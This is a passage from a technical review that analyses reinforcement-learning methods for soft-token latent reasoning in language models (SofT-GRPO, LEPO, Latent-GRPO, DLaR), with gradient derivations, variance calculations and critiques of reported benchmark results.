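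Tan and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight rollouts and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On MATH, accuracy rose from 8.94% to 14.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 5.28% to 7.08% for Llama 1B. Chains also became much shorter, falling from 57 latent steps to 10 in the Qwen model, because the loss averages over the length of each rollout and so gives each step of a short correct chain more credit than a step of a long one. Without the averaging, Llama fell to zero, but Qwen still reached 13.8% while using the maximum of 128 steps every time, so its gain in accuracy doesn't depend on shorter chains. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reinforcement learning raised MATH-500 accuracy from 45.8% to 52.4%, close to the 54.6% of the same model fine-tuned to reason in words. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from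 32.4% to 37.5%, above the 35.7% of the model that reasons in words.

These are clear improvements over the warm-started models, and the score function does reach the latent vectors here, because the update changes the density of the same head that produces them. But the starting points were low. For the distilled Qwen model, the baseline fine-tuned to reason in words scored 23.5% on MATH with chains of about 209 tokens. Zheng and colleagues measured 84.6% for that model before any fine-tuning on MATH-500, a subset of the same test, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Training on short written solutions lowered its accuracy far more than reinforcement learning on the latent chain raised it.

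## Gumbel noise added to token probabilities

Sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every token's log-probability and taking the token with the highest total. SofT-GRPO (Zheng et al.) and LEPO (Zhou et al.) add this noise but then mix the token embeddings according to these totals instead of taking one token. The resulting thoughts are random mixtures of real token embeddings. Adding Gaussian noise to an embedding almost never produces such a mixture.

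### From picking a token to mixing tokens

To draw Gumbel noise, take a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $\varepsilon = -\log(-\log u)$. Each candidate token $i$ gets its own draw, and its noisy score is

$$g_i = \log p_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Token $i$ has the highest noisy score with probability exactly $p_i$, a result known as the Gumbel-max trick. It holds because $e^{-\varepsilon_i} = -\log u_i$ is exponentially distributed with mean 1, like the waiting time for a random event. Dividing it by $p_i$ gives $e^{-g_i}$, the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $p_i$. The highest score corresponds to the shortest wait, and among independent events of this kind, each comes first with probability equal to its share of the total rate, which here is $p_i$.

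The softened form replaces the winner by a softmax over the noisy scores:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp(g_i/\tau_g)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j/\tau_g)}, \qquad z = \sum_i y_i\, e(i).$$

The Gumbel temperature $\tau_g$ controls how much the tokens are mixed. Near zero, the token with the highest score after noise is added gets almost all the weight, and at high values the weights become nearly equal. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* had already used this softening without further training, to keep soft thinking from always following the most probable token.

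Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the noise is $-0.2$ for A and $0.7$ for B. The noisy scores are $-0.71$ and $-0.22$, so B wins, and a model reasoning in words would write B. At $\tau_g = 0.1$ the weights are about 0.007 for A and 0.993 for B, so the thought is almost entirely B's embedding. At $\tau_g = 0.5$ they are about 0.27 and 0.73, so both embeddings contribute substantially.

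SofT-GRPO uses a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, 78% of draws from the 0.6/0.4 split put at least 99% of the weight on one token, compared with 19% at a temperature of 0.5. The method also keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.95 (top-p truncation), up to a maximum of five. When the first token alone reaches 0.95, the thought is exactly that token's embedding. Most of SofT-GRPO's "soft" tokens are therefore very close to ordinary tokens, sampled with nearly ordinary probabilities, and real mixtures appear only when two candidates have almost equal scores after the noise is added.

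Zheng and colleagues show one such mixture, a thought in a grade-school problem that blends "Yeah" and "No". They could not find this blend in the untrained model's output on 1,319 problems, and they take the blend as a sign that the trained model keeps several branches of reasoning open. But any step with two comparably likely tokens will occasionally produce an even blend by chance. They also didn't test whether the blend affected the answer.

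### The density of the noisy scores

During a rollout, the software stores the noisy scores and the mixture weights. The training pass rebuilds the thoughts from the weights and computes the probabilities $p_i$ that the current model gives at each step. The noise that would produce the stored score under the current model is $g_i - \log p_i$, and the Gumbel density of that noise gives the likelihood:

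$$\log \pi_\theta(g \mid x, z_{<t}) = \sum_i \Big[-(g_i - \log p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\Big].$$

Subtracting the same sum computed under the old weights, then exponentiating, gives the likelihood ratio that GRPO clips. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reuses this ratio in a model that handles images as well as text.

In the example, the log-density under the old weights is $-2.218$. If an update moves the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the implied noise becomes $-0.11$ and $0.58$ and the log-density rises to $-2.148$, so the ratio of the new density to the old is 1.07. If the model had sampled the word B, the ratio would have been $0.45/0.40 = 1.125$.

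Differentiating the log-density shows how the credit reaches each token:

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(g) = \sum_i \Big(1 - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\Big)\nabla \log p_i = \sum_i \big(1 - e^{-\varepsilon_i}\big)\nabla \log p_i,$$

where the second equality holds at the weights that generated the rollout. Since $e^{-\varepsilon_i}$ has mean 1, the coefficient on each token's log-probability has mean zero. Noise alone therefore pushes no token up or down on average, and a systematic push appears only when the noise is correlated with the reward.

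For noise of $-0.2$ on A and $0.7$ on B, the coefficients are $-0.22$ and $0.50$. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one logit lowers the other token's probability, so the net credit is $-0.39$ for A's logit and $+0.39$ for B's. If the rollout has a positive advantage, B becomes more probable. These numbers don't depend on $\tau_g$, although the rewarded thought does.

Zheng and colleagues write the coefficient as $1 - p_i e^{-g_i}$. Over all draws, this coefficient has the same distribution for every token. Their conclusion that the update emphasises low-probability tokens is true for a fixed noisy score $g_i$, because a less probable token needs more noise to reach that score.

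### What the extra noise costs

The update makes the stored noisy scores more or less likely, as *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) also explains, but the model receives only the embedding computed from them. This adds variance to the gradient, because the update also assigns credit to features of the noise that had no effect on the thought. It doesn't add bias, because the step from scores to embedding is a fixed calculation that can be treated as part of the environment.

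If the step is more confident, with a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the noise is the same as before, A still wins easily and has practically all the weight at $\tau_g = 0.1$. Yet the credit is $-0.48$ for A's logit and $+0.48$ for B's, so rewarding a thought that consisted of A makes A less probable. The estimator still updates in the right direction on average, because the credit for A's logit averages $+0.1$ over all draws that A wins, the same as in ordinary word sampling. Whenever only the identity of the winner affects the reward, SofT-GRPO's expected update is the same as that of REINFORCE on words, but SofT-GRPO needs more rollouts to estimate it.

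One source of variance is a constant added to every noisy score, which changes the density of the scores but not the mixture weights. The mixture weights have a proper density of their own, and using it would remove this source of variance. Zheng and colleagues instead use the density of the noisy scores, because several sets of scores can lead to the same soft token, which they think makes a density on soft tokens ill-posed. The table compares the variance of the credit to the most probable token's logit, for an advantage of 1.

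| What the update scores | Two candidates, top one at 0.6 | Five candidates, top one at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled word | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Mixture weights | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Noisy scores (SofT-GRPO) | 0.52 | 3.25 |

For $n$ candidates and a top probability of $p$, the three entries are $p(1-p)$, $(n-1)/(n+1)$ and $1 - 2p + np^2$. A confident step contributes almost no noise to the update with words, but more noise than an uncertain step with noisy scores.

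### Three models and five benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues trained two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained on the DeepScaleR problems, with groups of eight rollouts and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training took two to three times as long as word-token GRPO, mainly because generating the soft rollouts was slower. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with pass@1 first and pass@32 second.

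| Model | Untrained, words | GRPO, words | GRPO, soft decoding | SofT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 58.09 / 83.23 | 61.28 / 82.39 | 60.31 / 83.26 | 61.39 / 85.18 |
| Llama 3B | 25.79 / 56.26 | 32.60 / 55.32 | 32.60 / 57.28 | 32.83 / 57.06 |
| Qwen 7B | 73.62 / 88.07 | 73.69 / 88.12 | 73.76 / 88.01 | 73.74 / 90.18 |

SofT-GRPO beats word-token GRPO by an average of 0.13 points at pass@1 and 2.19 at pass@32 across the models. The pass@1 difference is too small to distinguish from noise. SofT-GRPO scores higher on seven of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, lower on seven and the same on one, and it scores lower on MATH-500 with all three models. The pass@1 figures average 32 attempts per problem, but two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and a third has 40. Treating the attempts as independent gives a standard error of up to half a point for the 1.5B model's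 average.

Results also vary between training runs. The published tables don't measure this variation, but Butt and colleagues did for Llama 3B trained on the same problem set. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH-500 when they sampled words from the word-trained model, and 1.6 points on both when they decoded soft-trained models with noisy soft tokens. The pass@1 results support parity at most, which is also what one would expect mathematically from thoughts that are nearly words.

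The pass@32 result deserves more weight, but a handful of problems have too much influence on the average. On a benchmark with 30 problems, solving one more raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. For the 1.5B model, four problems from the three small benchmarks account for 2.5 of the 2.79 points gained over GRPO, and for the 7B model, three problems account for 1.8 of 2.06. GSM8K is better evidence because it has over a thousand problems, and SofT-GRPO gains 1.1 to 1.2 points on it at pass@32 with all three models.

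Zheng and colleagues also sampled the 1.5B model 1,024 times on two of the small benchmarks. In one-sided tests, the advantage over GRPO was significant at pass@16 on AIME 2024 ($p = 0.0067$) and at pass@32 on AMC23 ($p = 0.022$), but not at pass@32 on AIME 2024 or pass@16 on AMC23 ($p = 0.13$ for both). These tests account for randomness in decoding, but not for variation between training runs.

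Differences in sampling are another possible explanation. In the tests, SofT-GRPO sampled at temperature 1.0 and the word baselines at 0.6, and a higher temperature generally raises pass@32. But when Zheng and colleagues tried word temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4 for the 1.5B model, SofT-GRPO stayed ahead. In training, word-token GRPO sampled from the whole vocabulary, while SofT-GRPO chose among at most five candidates. Sampling improbable words can push a model towards overconfidence, as the Gaussian results suggested, and truncation removes that pressure. This might explain why the 7B model's entropy fell almost to zero under word-token GRPO but stayed level or rose under SofT-GRPO. Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the difference to each update adjusting several tokens. A run of word-token GRPO with the same truncation would help decide between these explanations, but they don't report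 one.

With majority voting over 32 votes per problem, the 1.5B model scores 75.4% before training, 75.5% after SofT-GRPO and 70.9% after word-token GRPO, which suggests that SofT-GRPO mostly preserves variety that word-token training removes. Outside mathematics, on one science and two programming benchmarks, SofT-GRPO averages 59.1% at pass@1 and word-token GRPO averages 58.6%.

The clearest difference between SofT-GRPO and word-token GRPO is in the length of Llama's replies. They average 712 tokens after SofT-GRPO, compared with 5,254 after word-token GRPO and 2,837 before training, and accuracy is about the same after either method. Both Qwen models give somewhat longer replies after SofT-GRPO than after GRPO.

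### The comparison with Gaussian training

For Llama 3B trained on DeepScaleR, Zheng and colleagues report 47.2% at pass@1 and 83.4% at pass@32 on MATH-500, and 77.6% and 97.7% on GSM8K. They compare these results with the Gaussian method under noisy soft decoding, which scored 41.3% and 77.9% on MATH-500, and 75.5% and 95.2% on GSM8K. Butt and colleagues got results higher than these Gaussian scores when the fuzzy-trained version of the same model reasoned in words, with 46.5% and 83.3% on MATH-500, and 78.8% and 97.7% on GSM8K.

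Compared with these figures, SofT-GRPO has no advantage at pass@32, and at pass@1 it is ahead on one benchmark and behind on the other. The comparison is still uneven, because the Gaussian pass@1 figures come from greedy decoding and the pass@32 figures from sampling, while SofT-GRPO gets both from the same sampled attempts. With sampled words, the fuzzy-trained model's pass@1 falls to 38.6% and 69.8%. SofT-GRPO therefore has an advantage if the same decoding setting must be used for both pass@1 and pass@32. Zheng and colleagues don't report how their trained models perform with hard decoding, so it is unclear whether the mixtures contribute anything at test time.

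### Other noise and the narrow working range

The choice of noise affects pass@1 more than pass@32. Zheng and colleagues also tried Gaussian and Dirichlet noise. Gaussian noise on the probabilities left the 1.5B model below its starting point. Dirichlet noise, which draws random mixture weights centred on the model's probabilities, gave an average pass@1 of 56.8%, compared with 56.3% for the untrained model with soft thinking and 61.4% with Gumbel noise. Its pass@32 was 85.3%, about the same as the 85.2% with Gumbel noise. A high pass@32 is therefore not specific to the Gumbel likelihood, and it can occur even when training has barely improved pass@1.

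SofT-GRPO works only in a narrow range of settings. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the Gumbel temperature from 0.1 to 0.25, and again when they removed the top-p truncation. In both cases the model drifted far from its starting point. They suspect the soft tokens had moved into regions the model couldn't interpret, and consider numerical error unlikely because the divergence between the sampling and updated models stayed below $10^{-5}$. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) also attributes instability to the unconstrained Gumbel noise.

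Their explanation fits the temperature result well, because more mixing produces more inputs unlike anything in pretraining. Variance is another possible explanation for the truncation result. Without top-p truncation, a step where the top token has a probability of 99% still has five candidate tokens, and the credit to the top logit has a variance of about 3.9, compared with 0.01 for a sampled word. With truncation, only the top token remains, its renormalised probability is 1, and the step adds no noise to the update. Long reasoning chains have many of these high-confidence steps.

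Improbable tokens can do serious harm even before any update. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) adapts the SofT-GRPO recipe in a small chess experiment, where softening the distribution over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens led to incoherent output. The experiment became usable only after the noise was restricted to the 20 most probable tokens.

### LEPO's soft labels

LEPO draws its thoughts in the same way but doesn't compute the likelihood of the noise. It treats the mixture weights $y$ as if they were a label that the model should have predicted. For a rollout with advantage $A$, the objective is

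$$A\left[\sum_{t \le L}\sum_k y_{t,k}\log p_{t,k} + \sum_{t > L}\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, z, o_{<t})\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of latent steps and the $o_t$ are the words that follow. If $y$ were a one-hot vector, the first sum would turn into the second, and for this reason Zhou and colleagues call the gradient unified. The full objective also divides by the length of the rollout and penalises drift from the starting model. LEPO makes each update on fresh rollouts, so it needs no likelihood ratio.

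LEPO gives logit $k$ a credit of $A(y_k - p_k)$. In the earlier example, with $\tau_g = 0.5$ and an advantage of 1, the credit is $-0.33$ for A and $+0.33$ for B. At $\tau_g = 0.1$, it is $-0.59$ and $+0.59$, almost the $\pm 0.6$ of a sampled word. When a token gets nearly all the weight, a good reward always raises its probability, so LEPO avoids the reversed credit that SofT-GRPO gives on some draws. The variance also stays close to or below that of sampled words.

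The tradeoff is that LEPO has some bias. The latent term, which Zhou and colleagues accurately call a "soft surrogate objective", is not the log-density of anything the model sampled, and its mean under the noise isn't quite zero. At $\tau_g = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 0.6 gets an average weight of 0.586, so a good reward pushes the probabilities slightly towards an even split regardless of the noise. The effect is small at these settings and grows with the temperature.

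LEPO's latent phase is also short, set to 64 steps for Qwen 2.5 7B and 3B and 32 for Llama 3B. The model then continues in words, where much of the reasoning can still happen. The whole reply is limited to 2,048 tokens. The short latent phase may explain why Gumbel temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5 worked here, although 0.25 broke SofT-GRPO, whose chains run to thousands of thoughts. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks, again with pass@1 first and pass@32 second.

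| Model | Untrained | GRPO | LEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.20 / 64.01 | 43.51 / 67.56 | 45.30 / 69.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.50 / 61.50 | 34.59 / 62.73 | 36.06 / 64.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.99 / 57.04 | 27.73 / 58.20 | 29.80 / 60.92 |

LEPO beats GRPO at pass@1 on all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, a far more consistent result than SofT-GRPO's. But the experiment favours LEPO in two ways. Zhou and colleagues searched over five latent lengths and five temperatures for each model and chose the best settings on MATH-500, which is also one of the six test sets. The GRPO baseline for Llama is also weak. GRPO raised that model's MATH-500 accuracy only from 43.75% to 43.89%, while LEPO reached 46.5%. Zheng and colleagues got 48.3% from the same model with word-token GRPO, though they used different training problems and a much longer token limit.

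Zhou and colleagues also trained the 7B model with noise-free latent steps, so that only the words received score-function credit. Its average pass@1 was 42.8% and its pass@32 was 62.1%, below even the untrained model's 64.0%. This is direct evidence that deterministic thoughts reduce variety. But this run removed both the noise and the latent term in the update. A run that kept the noise and dropped only the latent term would show whether LEPO gains from crediting its thoughts or only from their variety. Noise alone has an effect, since adding it to the untrained 7B model raised pass@32 from 64.0% to 66.7% and left pass@1 unchanged.

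Luo and colleagues ran both Gumbel methods, SofT-GRPO and LEPO, on smaller models. On Qwen 1.5B, LEPO averaged 44.3% at pass@1 and 66.8% at pass@8, compared with 43.6% and 64.7% for SofT-GRPO and 40.7% and 63.3% for GRPO. On Llama 1B, all three were within about half a point of each other at pass@1 (LEPO's average is printed as 23.0%, but its own columns give 22.0%), and GRPO had the best pass@8. They ran SofT-GRPO at a Gumbel temperature of 0.5, so these results don't test its original recipe, though both models still improved on their starting points.

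Their own method, DLaR, keeps LEPO's objective and lowers the Gumbel temperature during training from 0.35 to 0.02, at which point the thoughts are practically words. It also raises the temperature slightly at steps where the model is uncertain. DLaR averages 27.9% at pass@1 on Llama 1B and 46.8% on Qwen 1.5B, the best results in the comparison. In the ablation, removing the adjustment for uncertainty lowers the Llama 1B average to 22.8%, but the adjustment can hardly account for the whole difference. At the confidence of over 97% that Luo and colleagues measured in the trained model, their formula changes the temperature by only about 1%. The five-point drop therefore suggests that results at this scale vary a good deal from run to run, which makes the smaller differences between SofT-GRPO, LEPO and GRPO hard to interpret.

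## Collapse in soft-token training and the Latent-GRPO corrections

SofT-GRPO is stable only while its thoughts stay close to single words. *Latent-GRPO* traces its collapse to three causes: rollouts that never finish, updates that oppose the reward, and correct first thoughts that average into an invalid one. The paper proposes a correction for each, and the corrected method, also called Latent-GRPO, outscores word-token GRPO with much shorter chains. The most important correction seems to prevent collapse, but probably not for the reason the paper gives.

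Latent-GRPO begins with Latent-SFT, a supervised stage that teaches a model to reason in compressed chains of soft tokens. Each soft token is a mixture of the ten most probable tokens. Llama 3.2 1B learned this format from grade-school problems, and Qwen2.5-Math 7B learned it from written solutions of up to about 4,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then adds Gumbel noise to vary the thoughts, as SofT-GRPO does.

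### Rollouts that never finish

Noise can push a thought into a region where the model no longer reasons coherently, and the rollout may then run on until the software cuts it off. Ordinary GRPO counts such a rollout as a failure. Latent-GRPO leaves it out of the group's mean and standard deviation and gives it an advantage of 0.

For example, a group of eight rollouts might include three that are correct, three that are wrong and two that hit the length limit. Ordinary GRPO gives the correct ones an advantage of $+1.29$ and the other five $-0.77$. With masking, the correct ones get $+1$, the wrong ones $-1$ and the unfinished ones 0. Masking therefore prevents incoherent chains from affecting the update, but also removes the penalty that would discourage them.

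Write $V = 1$ for a rollout that finishes and $V = 0$ for one that doesn't, and let $b$ be the accuracy among those that finish. With an exact likelihood, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the masked gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}[V]\;\nabla\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[VR]}{\mathbb{E}[V]}.$$

The fraction on the right is the accuracy among finished attempts. A model that finishes half its attempts and gets 60% of those right scores the same as one that finishes them all and gets 60% right. The score would also rise if a wrong answer were replaced by a chain that never ends.

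Llama evidently didn't exploit this loophole, since its trained chains average 21 thoughts and the limit is 128 tokens. Qwen's limit is 4,096 tokens and its chains on AIME 2024 average 2,548, so the mask probably removes some slow but coherent attempts as well as incoherent ones. The published ablations don't test masking separately.

### Tokens pushed down in successful rollouts

In SofT-GRPO, the update multiplies the gradient of each candidate token's log-probability by $A(1 - e^{-\varepsilon_i})$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon_i$ is the token's Gumbel noise. When the noise is negative, the factor in parentheses is negative, so a successful rollout lowers the token's probability and a failed one raises it. *Latent-GRPO* calls this a misalignment between exploration and optimisation, and treats it as the main cause of instability.

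But the sign is expected. Negative noise lowers a token's score below the model's default, so if the answer is right, the rollout is evidence, however weak, for a lower score. Word sampling behaves the same way, and no one regards that as a misalignment. If token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the model samples B and succeeds, REINFORCE lowers A's logit.

A likelihood gradient must average to zero over all possible draws, so if some draws push a token up, others must have negative coefficients that push it down.

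Latent-GRPO makes the noise positive by clipping it to the range from $-1.5$ to 3 and adding 1.5:

$$\varepsilon_i^+ = \mathrm{clip}(\varepsilon_i, -1.5, 3) + 1.5.$$

(The paper also adds a small positive offset, treated as zero here.) The update then uses the coefficient $1 - e^{-\varepsilon_i^+}$, which is never negative. In the running example, the noise is $-0.2$ for A and $0.7$ for B, so the shifted values are 1.3 and 2.2. The table compares the resulting credit for an advantage of 1.

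| Update | Coefficients on $\log p$ (A, B) | Credit to the logits (A, B) | Average logit credit over all draws (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled word B | 0, 1 | −0.60, +0.60 | 0, 0 |
| Two-sided noise (SofT-GRPO) | −0.22, +0.50 | −0.39, +0.39 | 0, 0 |
| One-sided noise (Latent-GRPO) | +0.73, +0.89 | −0.24, +0.24 | −0.16, +0.16 |

Both coefficients are now positive, but A's logit still goes down. The probabilities must sum to one, so the change in a token's logit depends on how its coefficient compares with the others. The credit for logit $k$ is the token's own coefficient minus $p_k$ times the sum of all the coefficients. For A, that is $0.73 - 0.6 \times 1.62 = -0.24$. According to the paper's appendix, a positive coefficient doesn't guarantee that its logit rises. The correction therefore doesn't remove the behaviour it was meant to remove, at least in the logits, which are what the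 network outputs.

One-sided noise produces nearly the same thoughts as two-sided noise, because the added 1.5 leaves the mixture weights unchanged and the clipping affects only about 6% of the noise draws. But training assigns credit to those thoughts differently under the two kinds of noise.

### A pull towards an even mixture

The last column of the table shows the real difference. With one-sided noise, the credit no longer averages to zero. Apart from the clipping, the new coefficient splits into two parts:

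$$1 - e^{-(\varepsilon_i + 1.5)} = (1 - e^{-1.5}) + e^{-1.5}\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon_i}) \approx 0.78 + 0.22\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon_i}).$$

The first part is a constant that does not depend on the noise. It raises the log-probability of every candidate equally, and the sum of those log-probabilities is largest when all the candidates are equally likely. The constant therefore pushes the mixture towards an even split in a successful rollout, and towards the tokens that are already most probable in a failed one. The second part is SofT-GRPO's coefficient, reduced to 22% of its size.

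For $n$ candidates, the average credit to logit $k$ is about $0.78\,(1 - n p_k)$ times the advantage. With two candidates at 0.6 and 0.4, the multipliers are $-0.16$ and $+0.16$, as in the table. With ten candidates and a top probability of 0.9, the top logit's multiplier is $-6.2$. When a single word is sampled instead, no logit's multiplier exceeds 1 in magnitude.

The constant 1.5 appears because Latent-GRPO shifts the noise but not the density that evaluates it. If it shifted the density too, the constant would cancel and the update would match SofT-GRPO's, apart from the clipping. The Latent-GRPO paper describes its objective as a surrogate, not an exact probability density. Yang and colleagues group Latent-GRPO with methods that need a tractable density for every thought, which is true of SofT-GRPO but not of the one-sided version.

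Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the pulls from successful and failed rollouts cancel where all the rollouts share the same context and have equal lengths. Once the chains diverge, the pulls cancel only partly, and training then tends to flatten the mixtures along successful chains and sharpen them along failed ones.

A second modification stops the coefficient from turning negative later. If an update raises a token's probability beyond its stored noisy score, an ordinary Gumbel density would push it back down, so Latent-GRPO reverses that gradient to keep pushing it up. This can't happen often. A token with a probability of 0.6 can grow by a factor of at most 1.67, which is enough to overtake its stored score in only about 7% of draws. With the listed batch sizes, the Qwen run makes one update per pass over a batch, so the reversal never took effect unless the run made several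 passes.

### Why training collapses without the shift

The ablation is the best evidence for one-sided noise. When it was removed and the other two corrections were kept, validation accuracy fell sharply and eventually collapsed in both the Llama and Qwen runs, and reply length became much less controlled. One-sided noise evidently matters, but removing it changes the sign of some coefficients, the constant pull and the size of the noisy part at once, so the ablation can't show that the sign was the problem.

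The size of the noisy part is a good candidate explanation. Shrinking SofT-GRPO's coefficient to 22% of its value reduces the variance of the noisy part by a factor of about 20. At a step with ten candidate tokens, where the top token has a probability of 0.99, the variance of the noise in that token's logit credit falls from 8.8 to about 0.4. SofT-GRPO avoided this noise through top-p truncation and collapsed without truncation. The mixtures in *Latent-GRPO* always contain ten tokens, so its two-sided runs are close to a setting in which SofT-GRPO failed. The shift may restore some of the stability that truncation provided.

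The constant pull could also help, because it works against thoughts in successful chains becoming single words. This effect matters more for a model trained to reason in mixtures during its warm start than for one that began with ordinary text. Multiplying SofT-GRPO's latent term by 0.22 without shifting the noise would separate the two explanations. If training still collapsed, the smaller noise could not be the only reason.

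In LEPO, Zhou and colleagues use the mixture weights as coefficients, and these are never negative either. In the running example at a Gumbel temperature of 0.5, they are 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. The one-sided coefficients, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.45 and 0.55, so they carry much less information about which token the noise favoured. LEPO's weights also stay close to the model's own probabilities on average, while the one-sided coefficients average to an even split. If stability required only non-negative coefficients, LEPO would provide them with far less bias.

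Other experiments also suggest that two-sided noise alone does not explain the collapse. Luo and colleagues ran SofT-GRPO on two ordinary models and it improved both, although they reported the best checkpoint of each run, which could hide a later collapse. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* uses the same two-sided density and reports gains over reasoning in words.

*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* goes further and applies the unmodified density to mixtures over a learned set of vectors, 12,288 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 24,576 for Llama 3B. Both models remained usable. Across five mathematics benchmarks, average pass@32 was 86.2% for Qwen and 60.7% for Llama, compared with 83.2% and 56.3% for the untrained models reasoning in words. Average pass@1 hardly changed, falling from 58.1% to 57.3% for Qwen and rising from 25.8% to 26.6% for Llama, well short of SofT-GRPO's results.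 A noisy but unbiased update might produce this weak learning without collapse, but the method also replaces the output layer and trains only small adapters in the rest of the network, so other causes are possible.

*Latent-GRPO* reports that SofT-GRPO, which has none of the three corrections, left Llama's average almost unchanged at 50.7%, while the ablated version of Latent-GRPO, which lacks only one-sided noise, collapsed. Taken at face value, these results suggest that masking and first-thought selection make two-sided training worse. Alternatively, the table may report a checkpoint from before the end of the ablation curves, or the two runs may have used different noise settings.

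### Several correct first thoughts

The remaining correction addresses a problem that reasoning in words doesn't have. Suppose some successful rollouts for 17 × 6 begin with "20" to compute 20 × 6 and subtract 18, while others begin with "10" to compute 10 × 6 and add 7 × 6. Reward raises the probability of both. A model that reasons in words samples one of them and continues with that method. A soft-token model without noise feeds itself a vector halfway between the two, which may not lead to either method.

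*Latent-GRPO* compares this to a known problem in continuous control. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a controller that averages the two options will steer straight into it. According to the paper, the harm should be greatest at the first thought, because every rollout starts from the same prompt and all the rewards act on the same prediction. Later thoughts follow different prefixes, so the rewards conflict less directly.

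At the first thought, the correction keeps the update from only one correct rollout and sets the advantage of the other correct rollouts to 0. All correct rollouts still contribute at later steps, and wrong rollouts contribute at every step. The method keeps the correct rollout with the highest average log-likelihood over all its steps, using the one-sided surrogate for the thoughts and ordinary probabilities for the answer tokens.

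This sounds like picking the path that the model finds most probable, but for the thoughts it isn't. The surrogate depends on the gap between a stored noisy score and the current log-probability. At the weights that generated the rollout, that gap is simply the shifted noise, so the model's probabilities drop out and each candidate contributes

$$-\varepsilon_i^+ - e^{-\varepsilon_i^+}.$$

This is largest when the noise is smallest. With ten candidates, a thought contributes about $-22.5$ on average, while a confident answer token contributes almost nothing. A correct rollout with 20 thoughts and five answer tokens would average about $-18.0$, and one with 15 thoughts and five answer tokens about $-16.9$. The rule therefore favours rollouts with few thoughts relative to answer length, and otherwise mostly those that happened to draw low noise.

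Even an arbitrary choice prevents two paths from reinforcing the same first thought in a single update. But the rule does not keep its choices consistent, so it may select the other path when the same prompt comes up again. The averaging it prevents within one update can therefore return over several updates.

The selection can also stop the constant pull from cancelling. With four correct and four wrong rollouts of equal length, the first thought receives four advantages of $+1$ and four of $-1$, so the pull cancels. After selection, one $+1$ and four $-1$ remain, which sum to $-3$. With an exact likelihood this imbalance would not matter on average, but the one-sided surrogate turns it into a push towards the more probable token. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the summed logit credit is about $+0.47$ for A and $-0.47$ for B. This push also makes an even mixture less likely at the first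 thought, so the correction might help even if the choice of path had no effect.

Removing the selection did less damage than removing one-sided noise. Llama still improved early on, though by less, and its training was less stable. Qwen's training became severely unstable much earlier. These results support keeping the selection, but they don't show that averaged first thoughts caused the damage. A more direct test would average two first thoughts that each lead to the right answer and measure how often the model still answers correctly.

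How much averaging matters also depends on how the model decodes. At SofT-GRPO's Gumbel temperature of 0.1, most thoughts are nearly single words, so a training rollout follows one path, much as a word chain does. Averaging is a more serious concern for the main Latent-GRPO results, because they use noise-free decoding, where the model always reads the full mixture.

*Soft Spatial Reasoning* raises the same concern about any step of a chain. A model may be unsure which of two red objects in an image is the ball, and the two readings may place the ball in different positions relative to a chair. Keeping both can preserve the right reading, but mixing them may also confuse the reasoning that follows. The paper adds a small controller that sets the softmax temperature at each step from the hidden state and the entropy of the next-token distribution. The model can then mix tokens heavily at one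 step and choose almost a single token at the next. This method beat versions with a fixed degree of mixing, which suggests the best amount varies from step to step. The comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by averaging two correct paths.

### Results on two models

The table gives average accuracy and chain length for both settings. The soft-token models were decoded without noise. The Llama averages cover GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic word problems. The Qwen averages cover MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA's science questions.

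| Training | Llama 1B accuracy | Llama 1B length | Qwen 7B accuracy | Qwen 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, supervised only | 52.70 | 63 | 29.91 | 4,798 |
| Words, then GRPO | 57.98 | 94 | 37.45 | 5,466 |
| Latent-SFT only | 50.46 | 20 | 26.95 | 1,309 |
| Latent-SFT, then SofT-GRPO | 50.73 | 20 | 24.38 | 1,491 |
| Latent-SFT, then Latent-GRPO | 58.32 | 21 | 41.72 | 1,649 |

Latent-GRPO improves on its starting point by 7.86 points on Llama and 14.77 on Qwen, while SofT-GRPO gains 0.27 points on Llama and loses 2.57 on Qwen. These large differences are the strongest reason to think that the corrections help as a package. The short chains come from the warm start, Latent-SFT, which had already reduced them to about a third of the length of the supervised word chains on Llama and just over a quarter on Qwen. Reinforcement learning then made them slightly longer.

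The comparison with word-token GRPO is less clear. On Llama, Latent-GRPO leads by only 0.34 points, and the whole lead comes from GSM8K, the set closest to its training problems. It scores 66.3% there, compared with 62.3% for GRPO. On the other three sets, GRPO averages 56.5% and Latent-GRPO 55.7%. The word-token run also collapsed during training, while Latent-GRPO stayed stable for all 10,000 steps, so better settings might have improved the baseline.

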